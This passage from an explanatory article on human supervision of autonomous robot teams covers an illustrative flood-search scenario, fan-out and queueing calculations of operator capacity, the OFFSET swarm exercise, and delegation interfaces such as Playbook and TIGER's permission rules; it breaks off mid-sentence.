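# Human supervision of autonomous robot teams: assigning goals and querying the robots' intentions and beliefs

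## What the operator of a robot team does

The operator of a robot team is one person who directs several robots by giving them goals, and the robots' own software works out the movements. The operator watches what the robots do and can step in. Engineers first described this way of working for power plants, aircraft and remote manipulators, and as of 2026 police forces, armies and driverless-taxi companies use some version of it. The operator does not have to steer the robots, but a robot that picks its own route can pick a bad one, for example because its map is out of date. The operator then has to find out what the robot is trying to do and what information it is acting on.

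### Five minutes of a flood search

Suppose a river has flooded a town. An operator in a command van supervises two drones, A and B, and a ground rover, C. One road bridge crosses the river, which cuts the town in half. People may have taken shelter in a school on the far side.

In the first minute, the operator types a single instruction to find anyone stranded at the school or in the streets around it. Planning software assigns the streets to drone A, the river banks to drone B, and the school building to rover C, which can drive through a doorway. The operator looks over the three routes on a map and accepts them.

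During the second minute, B passes over the bridge, and its camera picks up water running across the deck. B's software marks the bridge as closed and sends a warning to C by radio. C is behind a row of warehouses and never receives the warning.

The operator's screen now shows the bridge as closed, so the operator expects C to turn north, towards a railway crossing. C drives straight on. When the operator asks why, C replies that it is going to the school over the bridge, which is open according to a map from that morning. The operator asks B whether C has the warning. B says yes, because its software counts a message as delivered once it has been sent.

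In the fourth minute the operator halts C fifty metres short of the water, marks the bridge "closed" on C's map and lets C plan again. C's software chooses the railway crossing. The operator notices only then that A has been circling for ninety seconds over a warm shape on a roof, with a request on the screen to confirm that the shape is a person.

### From steering to supervising

The operator in the van never used a joystick. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a spectrum from direct control, where the user moves the robot without automated help, to supervisory control, where the user and robot exchange very high-level commands and feedback and the robot needs a good deal of intelligence of its own. Direct control does not scale well to a team. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) points out that a person who directly controls several robot arms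 has to attend to them one at a time while the others wait.

The classic account of supervisory control comes from a workshop of nine experts that the US National Research Council held in 1983. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the name to office supervisors, who give general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the operator sets up, occasionally adjusts and receives information from a computer that closes a control loop by itself, sensing the results of its actions and correcting them. C does this when it compares its position with its route and turns its wheels accordingly, whether or not anyone is watching. A broader sense includes computers that expand a command into detailed actions without checking the results. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that the two can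 look alike to the operator, who sees and acts only through the computer. For example, a rover that checks its progress and a rover that replays a script both appear as a dot moving along a line.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the operator's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. The operator monitors and makes small adjustments at short intervals. After intervening, the operator returns to instructing, as when the operator halted C and had it plan again. Learning affects planning more slowly. Before the next flood, for example, this operator might require drones to repeat a warning until the receiver acknowledges it. The workshop participants also wanted the computer to answer questions about what had happened and what would happen if the operator tried something, whereas this operator asked C for a reason.

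An operator's intervention does not always help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Robinson and colleagues compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous teams in search and rescue. Operators helped when they redirected robots to cover ground better or to get through difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or harmful.

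For a long time, it took several people to operate one robot. *Dialogue-Based Human-Robot Interaction for Space Construction Teams* (Jones and Rock, 2002) describes a system meant to reverse that ratio, built around short, fixed dialogues. The operator clicked on a robot and then on an object, and the software queried the robot and displayed a menu of only the tasks it could currently perform on that object. When the robot could still rotate but no longer move sideways, the menu offered only "Watch". The demonstration used one real robot, floating on air over a granite table, and the researchers entered its condition directly into the software instead of drawing it from the robot's monitoring systems. The demonstration is good evidence that a menu can follow a robot's abilities, but much weaker evidence that one person can run a team this way.

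The US defence research agency DARPA started with at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026), and its CODE programme then put one mission commander in charge of several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite positioning. DARPA's OFFSET programme planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes OFFSET's final exercise in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset, with no direct view of the site, issued tactics such as "Surveil" for a building, and a dispatcher program could choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small changes to it. The radio network needed a line of sight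 to its base station, and vehicles periodically dropped out of contact, a problem similar to C's behind the warehouses.

In 2026, supervising a robot team is routine in some trades and needs special permission in others. US civil rules still limit a person to one small drone at a time without a waiver. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, an announcement by the drone manufacturer Skydio, says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed a single Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four drones in September 2025, then gave similar approval to the New York Power Authority in January 2026 and twelve more agencies by late March. The pilot can start four inspections at once or send a fresh drone to replace one with a low battery. The trade site DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA's main question was the pilot's workload. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* notes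 that pilots of some delivery and farm drones already had approval to fly several at once. China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026) describes how rescuers in Guangxi used drones to restore mobile networks after a typhoon and sent robotic boats into dangerous floodwater. The Pentagon has opened a competition for software that turns a commander's plain-language instructions into orders for many vehicles. Driverless-taxi companies employ remote staff to answer queries from cars that keep driving themselves in the meantime, and these queries piled up quickly at Waymo during a San Francisco blackout.

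### Goals, plans, intentions and beliefs

A goal is a state that a robot is meant to bring about, set by either the operator or the robot's own software. C's goal is to be at the school. A plan is a sequence or tree of steps for reaching a goal, and C has a plan for each crossing. An intention is a goal the robot is currently committed to, together with the plan it has chosen for reaching that goal. For the first three minutes, C's intention was to reach the school over the bridge. If the operator had asked only for C's goal, the answer would have been correct but would not have revealed any problem.

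For the operator's purposes, a robot's intention need only be a commitment that the robot can announce and that changes what its teammates do. The word can suggest a mind, and Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* that they are imposing the notion on engineered systems, where people interpret it broadly. Such a commitment is enough in their own example, in which warehouse robots broadcast which package each intends to fetch so that two of them do not set off for the same one.

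A belief is whatever a robot's internal state represents as true, whether or not it is true. A nested belief is a belief about another agent's belief, such as "C believes that B knows the bridge is closed". Each of these can be wrong independently of the others, and each kind of error needs a different repair.

A robot can have the right goal but a bad plan. For example, Drone A might store the correct positions of all the streets and its correct battery level, but plan to search from the far edge inwards, so that its battery runs out before it reaches the houses nearest the school. The operator then has to ask for a different search order, rather than correct the drone's map.

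C's plan was reasonable, but it relied on the false belief that the bridge, the shortest way to the school, was open. In this case the operator has to correct the belief. Steering C to the railway crossing by hand would have kept it out of the water, but the bridge would still have been marked as open on its map, and C could have headed for the same bridge on the way back.

B correctly believed that the bridge was closed, but its software wrongly represented C as knowing this too, so B had no reason to resend the warning. Correcting C's map doesn't fix that error. B's next warning could be lost in the same way, and an operator who checked B's camera, map and flight would find nothing wrong.

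Robots can also disagree about a simple fact even when no message is lost. Jones and Rock simulated two robots that saw the same cone but stored different positions for it, so the operator's display showed two cones. They then added a program that matched up the robots' observations. Given the rule that only one cone existed, the program merged the two into one, and the operator could still view both original positions. The robots did not check the table again, so the same rule would have hidden a real cone if there had been two side by side.

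### What the robot's software stores

Some robots store their beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions as separate entries in memory. A program that does this and chooses its actions from those entries is called a BDI agent, for beliefs, desires and intentions. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes beliefs as information about the agent itself, other agents and the environment, which may be incomplete or incorrect. Beliefs can therefore include B's mistake about C as well as C's mistake about the bridge.

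Koeman and colleagues work with a BDI programming language called Gwendolen, in which a plan has the form

*event : {guard} ← deeds*

The event triggers the plan, for instance the arrival of a new goal. The guard is a condition that must follow from the agent's current beliefs and goals. The deeds are the plan's steps, which can be physical actions, changes to beliefs or further goals. C could hold two plans for the event "new goal: be at the school", one with the guard "bridge open" and one with the guard "railway crossing open". The program repeatedly takes an intention from a queue, collects the plans that match it, picks one, carries out the next deed and reads the sensors before moving to the next intention.

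This makes a BDI agent's choices traceable, but the trace can explain less than one would hope. By default, Gwendolen takes the first matching plan in the order the programmer wrote them. If C's store lists both crossings as open, C may take the bridge only because that plan comes earlier in the file, and a complete answer to "why the bridge?" would have to include this. C's beliefs can also be out of date. In the simplified version of the language that Koeman and colleagues set out, the sensor step deletes only beliefs that came from the sensors, so an entry loaded from the morning's map stays until some plan removes it, even if C's own camera shows the water.

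A robot that runs on a learned policy has no such entries. The policy is a neural network trained to turn camera images and other readings into movements. Any information it has about the bridge is spread across many numbers in the network, none of which is labelled "bridge open". A language model is also a neural network. It can produce the sentence "I am going to the school over the bridge", but it has no labelled intention in memory to copy that sentence from. Engineers can attach a separate goal list or map to either kind of robot. The operator can then read these, but still has to find out whether the network acts on them.

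### The operator's limits

Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator's limited attention, perception and action. Overload occurs when that demand exceeds what the operator can handle in the time available. In the OFFSET exercise, Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload continuously, partly from sensors they wore. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates counted as overload, which suggests that the peaks in workload were short.

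Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. While sorting out C's route, the operator had good situation awareness of C but almost none of A, which was already circling over the roof. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (2024), Endsley, Dixon and colleagues found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. Wong and Seet found that supervising more robots raises workload and can reduce situation awareness, according to the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026).

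Some early evidence suggests that removing robots from a team does not immediately reduce the operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in which one drone vanished. The viewers named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Compared with ratings for a swarm of unchanged size, ratings tended to be the same or higher after a small decrease in the number of drones, and the same or lower after a small increase. With changes of eight or more drones, these differences faded, while accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. The effects were modest, and the viewers did not have to assign tasks or sort out problems as an operator does. Hunt and colleagues doubt that anyone can name a universal limit on team size, because fan-out, the number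 of robots that one operator can keep working effectively, varies with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

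## Working out how many robots one person can supervise

An engineer can estimate fan-out for a particular robot, task and set of controls from two durations. Neglect time is how long the robot works acceptably without the operator's attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. If a rover can drive for three minutes before it needs twenty seconds of help, the operator has those three minutes for the other robots.

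### The fan-out formula

Write NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time. Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that cycle. The number of robots that would fill all of the operator's time, the fan-out FO, is therefore

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If each robot can work unattended for 180 seconds (NT) and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention (IT), the cycle lasts 200 seconds and the operator can serve ten robots in turn before the first needs help again. At any moment, nine robots are working and the operator is helping the tenth.

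In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derived this formula by inverting the share of a user's time that one robot takes up, IT/(IT + NT). They used the term "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" because most of the effort is thinking, which is hard to time. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time depends on the terrain as well as the robot, since denser trees stop it sooner. Other robots perform gradually worse while neglected, so someone has to choose a minimum acceptable level of performance. A stricter minimum gives a shorter neglect time and a smaller fan-out.

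Neglect time can be measured by giving a robot a random starting point and goal, then timing how long it keeps making progress. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, however, users often intervened earlier because they could see a robot heading into a dead end while it was still getting closer to its target. Similarly, Rover C in the flood was approaching the school at a good speed, so it would have counted as making progress until it reached the water. Timing the gap between instructions accounts for early interventions, but the result then also depends on the user, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

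A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagined a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but each order could take so long to write that the operator ends up handling fewer robots.

Researchers can also measure fan-out directly, by adding robots until the team stops doing better, or by giving the operator too many robots and counting how many are working at a time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out and the time that robots stayed active, then used their version of the equation to calculate the interaction effort. Measured fan-out can be lower than the value calculated from the formula. Two targets can occupy only two robots, and robots that start close together get in each other's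 way. Each extra robot also gives the operator more to remember, which lengthens interactions with all the other robots.

### Time that robots spend waiting

The operator can only keep ten robots going if they ask for help one at a time and the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a robot spends waiting, WT:

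FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 20 seconds before the operator starts to help it, the estimate drops from 10 to 180/40 + 1, or 5.5. This wait can include time in a queue while the operator helps another robot and time before the operator notices that the robot needs help.

This formula counts each second a robot waits as a second of the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator is idle and has not noticed the problem. But while a robot queues, the operator is helping another robot, so the formula counts those seconds twice and tends to underestimate how many robots one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell presented the result as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

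They tested the idea with twelve people, each supervising four simulated military drones. The drones already had targets and routes, and the operators had to replan when circumstances changed. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with thirteen. Three people used a table of times, three used a graphical timeline, and three used a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. For the last three, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

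Most of the waiting happened because operators didn't notice that a drone needed attention. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for the interaction itself, and made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The smallest drop was for operators who only had to veto weapons actions. Operators who received suggestions spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed late in the session. Only three people used each display, so the evidence for ranking the displays is weak, but the waits substantially reduced estimated capacity on all of them.

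Drone A's ninety-second wait above the roof could belong in either category. A was in a queue because the operator was busy with C, but the operator also hadn't seen A's request. Cummings and Mitchell worked from mouse clicks and time stamps, and would have recorded the wait as queueing if the operator went straight from C to A. A faster way of dealing with C would have shortened the wait, and a more noticeable alert might have too.

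### The operator as a server

Researchers use the mathematics of queues to estimate the waits before building a system. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a simulation by Donmez and colleagues that represents the operator as a server handling one task at a time. Utilisation is the fraction of time the server is busy. If the robots make two requests a minute and each takes 24 seconds to answer, on average, the operator is busy for 48 seconds of every minute, so utilisation is 80 per cent.

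In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and the answers vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones. If ρ is utilisation and S is the average time per answer, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is

wait = ρS / (1 − ρ)

At 80 per cent utilisation, this comes to 0.8 × 24 / 0.2 = 96 seconds, or 1.6 minutes. With the same 24-second answers, the wait grows as follows:

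| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50% | 24 seconds |
| 1.75 | 70% | 56 seconds |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 minutes |
| 2.25 | 90% | 3.6 minutes |

The final increase of a quarter of a request per minute adds two minutes to the average wait. An operator who is busy 90 per cent of the time still has some free time, but it comes when there are no requests to handle, and they can't save it for the next rush.

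These figures are long-run averages, and they hold only if the requests are independent. In a flood they often aren't, since one closed bridge or failed radio mast can stop several robots at once, and such bursts make the waits much longer. Less variation in answer times would shorten the waits, and if every answer took exactly 24 seconds, the mean waits would halve. Answers can also get slower as the operator gets busier. Hussein and Abbass cite evidence that people take a long time to recover from interruptions, and that constant switching between tasks makes them slower and more prone to error. If switching lengthened the average answer from 24 to 27 seconds, the mean wait at two requests a minute would rise from 1.6 minutes to about four.

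The formula also uses the same rate of requests however many robots have already stopped, whereas in a small team a stopped robot usually makes no new requests. The difference is large for the ten robots with an NT of 180 seconds and an IT of 20 seconds. If those times vary at random and stopped robots make no new requests, the operator is busy 83 per cent of the time and the mean wait is about 40 seconds. The simple formula gives 99 seconds for the same utilisation. Even with the shorter wait, only about seven and a half of the ten robots are working at any moment, compared with nine if their requests never overlapped.

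Designers often quote 70 per cent as the highest utilisation that an operator can sustain. Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier studies that found significantly worse performance above that level, but their own experiment did not test it. Their results also suggest that utilisation is the wrong thing to limit. They recorded a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was inactive, so the largest delays built up while the operator counted as idle. The queue formula shows no sudden change at 70 per cent, where it gives a wait of 56 seconds. That wait would do little harm to a drone circling with a full battery but would be far too long for a rover driving towards a flooded bridge. It makes more sense to decide how long each kind of request can safely wait and calculate the utilisation limit from that.

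### One commander and a hundred vehicles

These calculations all treat each robot as a separate customer. The commanders in the OFFSET programme could manage larger numbers because they gave orders to groups. Suppose a 20-second order sets ten robots to work and all ten need their next order at the same time. The group then counts as one customer, and a fan-out of ten means ten groups, or 100 robots. But if one robot gets stuck, the operator has to deal with it separately.

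Adams and colleagues let the commander assign a tactic to individual vehicles or to a labelled group, or leave the choice of vehicles to the dispatcher program. A tactic is a kind of play, which is a named team plan that the operator can call and adjust. Before each shift, the team wrote a mission plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to get around one another when blocked. If one stayed blocked, the commander could order a "Nudge", which made a drone climb a little and plan again.

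The final exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Printed tags stood in for people, explosives and other objects. Some tags could disable a robot until a simulated medic revived it, so the commander often had to work out whether a returning drone had finished its job or been disabled. Both commanders were developers of the system who had been on the project since 2017, and each used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The researchers collected workload data from them over twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room because of rain.

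#### Measuring the commanders' workload

In the standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Hunt and colleagues point out that people fill it in after the task, so a system can't use it to determine when to help. Physiological measures such as heart rate and brain activity can follow workload as it changes, but they also respond to other things. Adams and colleagues asked the commanders for workload ratings from 1 to 7 about every ten minutes, and also calculated a workload score every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise.

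The score combined estimates of mental, physical, speech, hearing and visual workload into a number out of about 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The researchers took this threshold and the neural networks behind the estimates from earlier laboratory work, in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft. They couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so for visual workload they used an average from a model of that laboratory task, even though watching the vehicles was a large part of the job. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and they replaced its missing readings with random values from a realistic range.

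The physical part of the score seems to have responded to stress. On the day important visitors came to watch, it rose to overload levels at times when the commander was moving too little to explain the rise. The score is therefore a better guide to when the work became harder than to whether a commander had reached a limit.

#### What caused the overload

The published overload figure of 3.2 per cent comes from dividing the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones. As a share of all the estimates it is 3.1 per cent. The average hides large differences between shifts, which do not follow the number of vehicles:

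| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Overload estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 5 of 574 (0.9%) |
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17th, 12:00 | 30 to 125, real or simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 |

On the 16th, the visitors' day, the team wanted to launch everything at once, and many vehicles blocked each other. The commander would usually have let them sort themselves out, but began issuing new tactics early because people were watching. Both the highest score of the exercise and the longest overload that day came while the commander was trying to understand what the robots were doing. The highest score came at 10:07, as the commander tried to find out which vehicles were still blocked and why others were coming back. The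 overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active, how many had been disabled and how many needed new batteries.

On the 17th, the radio network kept failing. The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the team restarted its software with 30 simulated vehicles and the commander tried to issue tactics that did not go through. Less than half an hour later, the same commander was supervising more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the workload score mostly stayed in the normal range.

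The commanders' own accounts are consistent with this. One felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It assigned both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The same commander said "we were flying blind" when sending orders while the positions on screen were at least half a minute old. The other commander had the higher scores but never felt overloaded enough for performance to suffer. Both said that talking to colleagues outside the headset added to the work.

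#### How far the "yes" goes

The detailed results from Adams and colleagues support a narrower claim than the plain yes they give to the question in their title. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely" and reports up to 250 vehicles deployed at once. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The count reached 103 only after the team added simulated vehicles, and it includes every vehicle used at some point, so fewer may have been moving at once. The largest fleet, on the 18th, had two commanders who divided the town between them. One found the work easier than usual and the other found it harder, but the researchers recorded workload only for the first.

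The exercise was also not designed to find a limit. The researchers did not compare the same mission with 20, 50 and 100 vehicles, or compare developers with newly trained operators. They report that the commanders completed their missions, but give no score to show whether fewer vehicles would have done as well. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety hazards and told the commander which tactics to issue. The exercise is good evidence that an expert with this kind of support can direct a very large group while the automation works. It is much weaker evidence that an operator with a week's training and no technical support could do the same in a flooded town.

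### Teams that change size

A robot team's size usually changes during a mission as batteries run down and replacements arrive. The fan-out formula doesn't account for what the operator was doing a minute earlier, but the drone-clip experiments by Hunt and colleagues suggest that this may matter. They think ratings were higher after small decreases because the effort of following a larger group lingers. One participant found it "a bit of a relief" when the number dropped, after trying so hard with the larger group. The effect faded with larger changes, perhaps because these force people to start afresh.

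They suggest that designers add robots a few at a time, and perhaps remove them in larger batches. Adding robots gradually is easy, because a dispatcher can stagger the launches. The evidence for both suggestions is thin, because the two studies had only 16 and 18 participants, and the researchers compared averages without reporting tests of statistical significance. Operators also lose robots unexpectedly and have to find out what happened to each one, which the people watching the clips didn't have to do.

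### What the law allows

Legal limits are far below a hundred robots per person. Under Part 107, the US rule for small civil drones, a pilot still needs a waiver to fly more than one, and the recent waivers for police forces allow at most four. In late 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that required at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis.

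A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but it leaves out how often each vehicle needs help and for how long. Four drones that each work for 180 seconds and then need 20 seconds of attention would take up 40 per cent of a pilot's time. If each interaction instead took 82 seconds, the average in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the same four drones would need about 125 per cent of the pilot's time, so the pilot could not keep up.

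## Assigning a goal and its limits

The time an operator spends on each robot depends partly on how detailed the order is. The flood operator typed a single sentence in seconds but left out the water, the time of day and whether C could choose its own way across the river.

### What a complete assignment contains

A fuller version of the same order might look like this:

| Element | Entry for the flood search |
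|---|---|
| Outcome | The operator has a location for every person in the school and the surrounding streets |
| Limits | C stays out of water, and the drones stay clear of the rescue helicopter |
| Resources | Drones A and B, rover C and two spare batteries; a third battery stays in the van for the medics |
| Priority | The school comes before the streets |
| Deadline | 16:00, when the rescue boats set out |
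| Decisions left to the robots | Routes and search order, except where to cross the river |
| Reports and stops | Report every possible person and every closed road at once; C stops at the river if it has lost radio contact on the way |

If the operator deletes the outcome and keeps only a list of routes, a drone can fly along every street, photograph only treetops and mark its task as complete. Without the limit on water, C may drive through a flooded underpass because it is the shortest way. Without the entry on resources, the planning software may use the medics' battery for ten more minutes of searching. Without a priority, a drone with enough charge for one more flight may search the streets nearest the van because they are the quickest to finish. Without a deadline, the software can choose a thorough search that ends an hour after the boats have left.

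When an order doesn't list the decisions left to the robots, the software's default applies. One default would make C ask about every turn, and another would let it choose a river crossing on its own. The rule about stopping would have made the most difference in the flood. C missed B's warning because C was out of radio contact, so the rule would have stopped it at the river even if the operator had noticed nothing.

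Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five kinds of instruction by what the robot has to do. A robot given a goal must reach it by any means available. A robot given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. The drone that photographed treetops carried out its plan, but would have failed at the goal. The supervisor can also name actions or states to avoid, or ones to include. In all four cases, the robot must report if it can't comply. The fifth kind is a policy, which assigns values to different outcomes so that the robot can choose between them in situations nobody foresaw.

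### What people leave unsaid

Even the fuller order relies on assumptions that the operator would never think to write down. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, give the example of asking someone to fetch an object "without waking the baby". Most people who saw a sleeping baby would move quietly without being told, but a robot needs the constraint stated explicitly. A human searcher who found an injured person in the school would probably stay after noting the location, but the table contains no instruction for C to do so.

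Leahy and Siu list fifteen expectations, mostly from psychology, that people commonly have of each other. For example, people expect others to move efficiently towards their goals, and they take unusually fast movement as a sign of urgency. To find the expectations for a particular job, Leahy and Siu suggest interviewing experts and watching them work, because experts stop mentioning what they do automatically. Engineers would then draw up a grid of expectations against parts of the robot and look for clashes. For instance, a robot that searches the likeliest places first may zigzag and look inefficient. The engineers can change the search pattern or warn the operator about it.

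This is a proposal, and Leahy and Siu leave it to later work to test whether it reduces the number of redesigns. It would catch only the expectations that someone thought to put in the grid, but it would let people do much of the work before anyone is waiting on a roof to be rescued.

### How much authority to give

In a second paper, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) sets out seven levels of authority. With full authority, the robot acts without telling anyone. At the next level, it acts and then informs the supervisor. At the next four levels, in descending order, it acts unless the supervisor overrides it, waits for approval, only recommends a plan, or only comments on the supervisor's plan. At the lowest level, it has no authority. Miller points out that the level can differ between parts of one task. C could have full authority to choose its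 streets and still need approval to cross the river.

The override level appeals to busy operators because they don't have to do anything when the robot is right. It protects them only if they notice a mistake in time, and Miller acknowledges that they may not. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems waited far longer on average than the 30 seconds some operators had to use their veto. If the operator usually notices a problem only after the veto period ends, the robot in effect has full authority.

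### Calling a play

Miller, Parasuraman and colleagues developed Playbook to let an operator give a short order when time is tight and a detailed one when the details matter. As *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation delegation interfaces* sets out, Playbook requires the operator and the software to share a tree of tasks. A whole mission, such as searching a building, is at the top of the tree. It divides into getting there, searching and returning, and "getting there" divides into crossing the river and driving to the door. Because the software stores this tree, the operator doesn't have to mention every step.

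Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft, which worked as follows:

1. The operator picks a play by name. The prototype offered three, including "Airfield Denial".
2. The operator fills in the play's required parameters. For Airfield Denial, these are a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the operator can select on a map.
3. The operator opens any sub-task that needs more detail. Under "Ingress", the flight towards the target, the choices include flying in formation or dispersed. The menus list only the options that are currently feasible, and the operator can leave any sub-task open.
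4. The operator presses "Finish Plan". A planning program works out the remaining steps, or reports that it can't, for instance because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.
5. The operator approves the plan, either before the aircraft start or while they are already carrying it out.

Five selections could be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. A play for the flood might require a building and a search radius, and the operator could specify the railway crossing for C and leave everything else unspecified. However, the feasibility check depends on the accuracy of the planner's data. The flood operator checked C's route before accepting it, but the map showed the bridge as open.

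The prototype accepted tasks but not goals. An operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not ask for a particular airfield to be out of action. Miller thought a modest change to the task tree would allow this. He had also not yet built a way for operators to forbid something, such as flying through a certain valley, or to write new top-level plays.

### The RoboFlag experiments

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants commanded up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They controlled the robots with plays, waypoints (points on the map for a robot to move to), or both.

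In the first experiment, where the opponents were unpredictably offensive or defensive, the Playbook interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. This suggests that operators benefit from being able to take over when a play doesn't suit the situation.

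The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, describes in more detail. They varied in two ways:

- Participants could order movements to waypoints, plays such as "patrol border", or "superplays" that gave several robots an offensive, defensive or mixed strategy.
- Participants could command one robot at a time, the whole team, or a group of their choice.

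Four interfaces fixed both the type of command and the number of robots. The other four let participants choose the group, and the most flexible one also let them choose the type of command. Participants did better on the flexible interfaces with four robots, but not with eight. They also rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four, and higher with waypoints alone than when they had plays.

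One explanation is that choosing takes effort that operators with eight robots can't spare. Furukawa tried to test this with a computer model of the operator, running it 1,000 times for each interface and team size. The model also produced higher workload with eight robots, and high workload on the most flexible interface. But Furukawa had assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options, and that operators would need to step in more often with eight robots. For waypoints with a choice of group, for example, he set the probability of stepping in at 40 per cent instead of 20. The model therefore shows only that the explanation fits the ratings, because these assumptions already contained much of the result.

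The experiments support giving operators both plays and manual control of a small team. Extra flexibility stopped helping with larger teams in this game, but that doesn't show that plays themselves stop working. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one user in the OFFSET programme controlled 174 vehicles with tactics partly inspired by playbooks.

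### Standing rules for permission and advice

An operator can also write rules that apply to many tasks, instead of adding the same limits to each one. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a system for writing such rules, from SRI International. The prototype, TIGER, directed simulated trucks and helicopters that gathered information after a hurricane in Central America. These were BDI agents, so the rules could refer to their beliefs, goals and intentions.

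A permission rule lists actions that need the operator's approval, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3. A consultation rule passes a decision to the operator, such as where to put a staging base. A strategy preference sets which methods the agent should favour, such as using helicopters only in areas that are inaccessible to trucks for more than a week. The operator can also ask for reports at regular intervals or after particular events.

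TIGER enforced permission rules when an agent chose a plan. The software ranked the suitable plans as usual and checked the best one against the rules. If a rule matched, it asked the operator for permission. If the operator refused, it moved on to the next plan, until it found one that was allowed or had no plans left. With the rule "ask before crossing the river", C would have proposed the bridge, received a refusal and then proposed the railway crossing. The operator would not have had to notice that C had failed to turn north.

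The wording of a rule matters most when the radio fails. One of Myers and Morley's examples requires an agent to consult "when in radio contact", so the agent decides alone when it is out of contact. That is sensible for choosing a staging base in a hurry but would be wrong for C, which was most likely to have an outdated map after losing contact. Myers and Morley also let agents do anything that no rule covers, so the operator has to foresee which decisions are dangerous. Each permission rule adds requests to the operator's queue, which is a reason to reserve such rules for decisions that could lose a robot or harm someone.

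### Questions that send drones out

Sometimes the operator wants information and doesn't care which robot collects it. *Leveraging active queries in collaborative robotic mission planning* (2024) describes software that turns a request for a 3D model of an area into goals for several drones. The operator selects the area and can specify, for example, at least 20 measured points per square metre. The software then looks for the cheapest way to answer, usually in this order:

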